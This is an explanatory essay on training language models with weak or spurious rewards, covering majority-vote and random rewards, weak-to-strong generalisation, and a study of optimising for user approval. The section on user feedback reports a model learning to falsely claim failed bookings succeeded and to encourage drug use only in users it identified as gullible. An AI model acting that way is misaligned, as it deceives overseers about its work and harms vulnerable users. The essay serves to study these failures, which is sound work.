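Rewarding the model's most common answer worked nearly as well as rewarding the correct one, even though it added no outside information. To see how this can happen, suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it usually gives the same wrong answer and is right only 20 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 48 per cent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent.

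The model gains 22 points by more consistently giving right answers it could already produce. It also stops giving the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 30 questions, and further training of this kind can't bring them back. A model whose most common answers are usually wrong would get worse.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's answers less varied. They argue that this helps when a model is already mostly right and can harm it when the problems are too hard. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when they trained it with random rewards on harder competition problems. But less variety wasn't necessary for improvement, since in some unclipped runs the model improved while its answers became more varied.

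The effect of self-generated rewards also depends on the model family. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on ten models. One method rewards the majority answer, and the other trains on a single question. Both worked well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. When Zhou's model trained on its own judgements of its answers, it accepted more of its answers, but its accuracy did not improve.

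Random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues used them to train a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and performance collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, and its performance didn't collapse. Chen and colleagues argue that memorised questions can't explain the gains, because a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test failed to improve. That result only shows that memorisation isn't enough by itself, and they acknowledge that the models behind the Llama version had also seen parts of MATH-500.

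### Learning from a weaker teacher

Before these experiments, Burns and colleagues asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) whether a model could learn more from poor feedback than the feedback contained. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, with the weak model standing in for a human who has to supervise a more capable system. They hoped the labels would bring out what the strong model already knew, so that it would do better than the weak one.

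A strong model can learn the true rule from a flawed teacher if the teacher's mistakes are irregular. Random errors in a minority of yes-or-no labels weaken the average push towards the right answers but don't reverse it, and the model may find the true rule easier to learn than a list of exceptions. If the teacher always fails on the same kind of question, the mistakes form a rule that the model can learn too.

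Later theory supports weak-to-strong generalisation but adds conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model predicting numerical values outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the teacher must be fairly reliable, and that training the student for too long makes it copy the teacher's errors. A model trained on weak labels may therefore outperform its teacher, but developers cannot assume that it will.

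### Users who can be influenced

User feedback can be weak in a more dangerous way, because a model can sometimes influence the person giving it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model to write more like the best-rated ones and less like the worst-rated ones.

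In one task, the model had to book tickets or restaurant tables with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about temptations such as taking drugs. When all of them approved of being encouraged, the model learned to encourage them. Before training, the model had behaved well in both tasks.

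The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users in the second task open to this influence. The model's context contained notes about each user, such as that the person was gullible. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in users who would reward it and gave the others appropriate advice.

A small group can have this effect because the model can distinguish its members from other users. Suppose a harmful reply gains 1 point of approval from a user who can be influenced and loses 1 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone would change average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to the 2 per cent who can be influenced would change the average by +0.02. The gradient in that direction is small, but no disapproval from other users counteracts it.

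The experiment also works as a reversal test within a single model, because the two groups of users rated the same kind of reply in opposite ways and the model's behaviour towards them moved in opposite directions. In follow-up experiments where half the users could be influenced, Williams and colleagues found similar targeting with arbitrary user traits. Prior knowledge could not have linked these traits to approval, so such targeting can arise without the model already associating gullible people with flattery.

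Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The users were simulated and the notes made them unusually easy to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

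### What the gradient guarantees

A small enough step of size η along the exact gradient changes the expected reward by about η times the gradient's squared length, which is never negative. An estimate of the gradient from sampled answers can be wrong on any one step but points the right way on average. This guarantee applies only to the reward used in training. In the booking task, training raised approval as intended while the model became less honest.

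When the reward is a fair coin flip, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model answers, so the true gradient is zero and the guarantee is of no use. Qwen's 21.4-point gain in accuracy with this reward had to come from the algorithm's side effects or chance, acting on what the model had already learned.

A rising score after training therefore needs a control, just as repeated attempts need a resampling baseline. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026 recommends training a second copy of the model with spurious rewards and comparing the two. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, so at most about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards clearly depended on the information in them. On random arithmetic, random rewards gave no reliable gain, so almost all of the improvement from correct rewards depended on that information.
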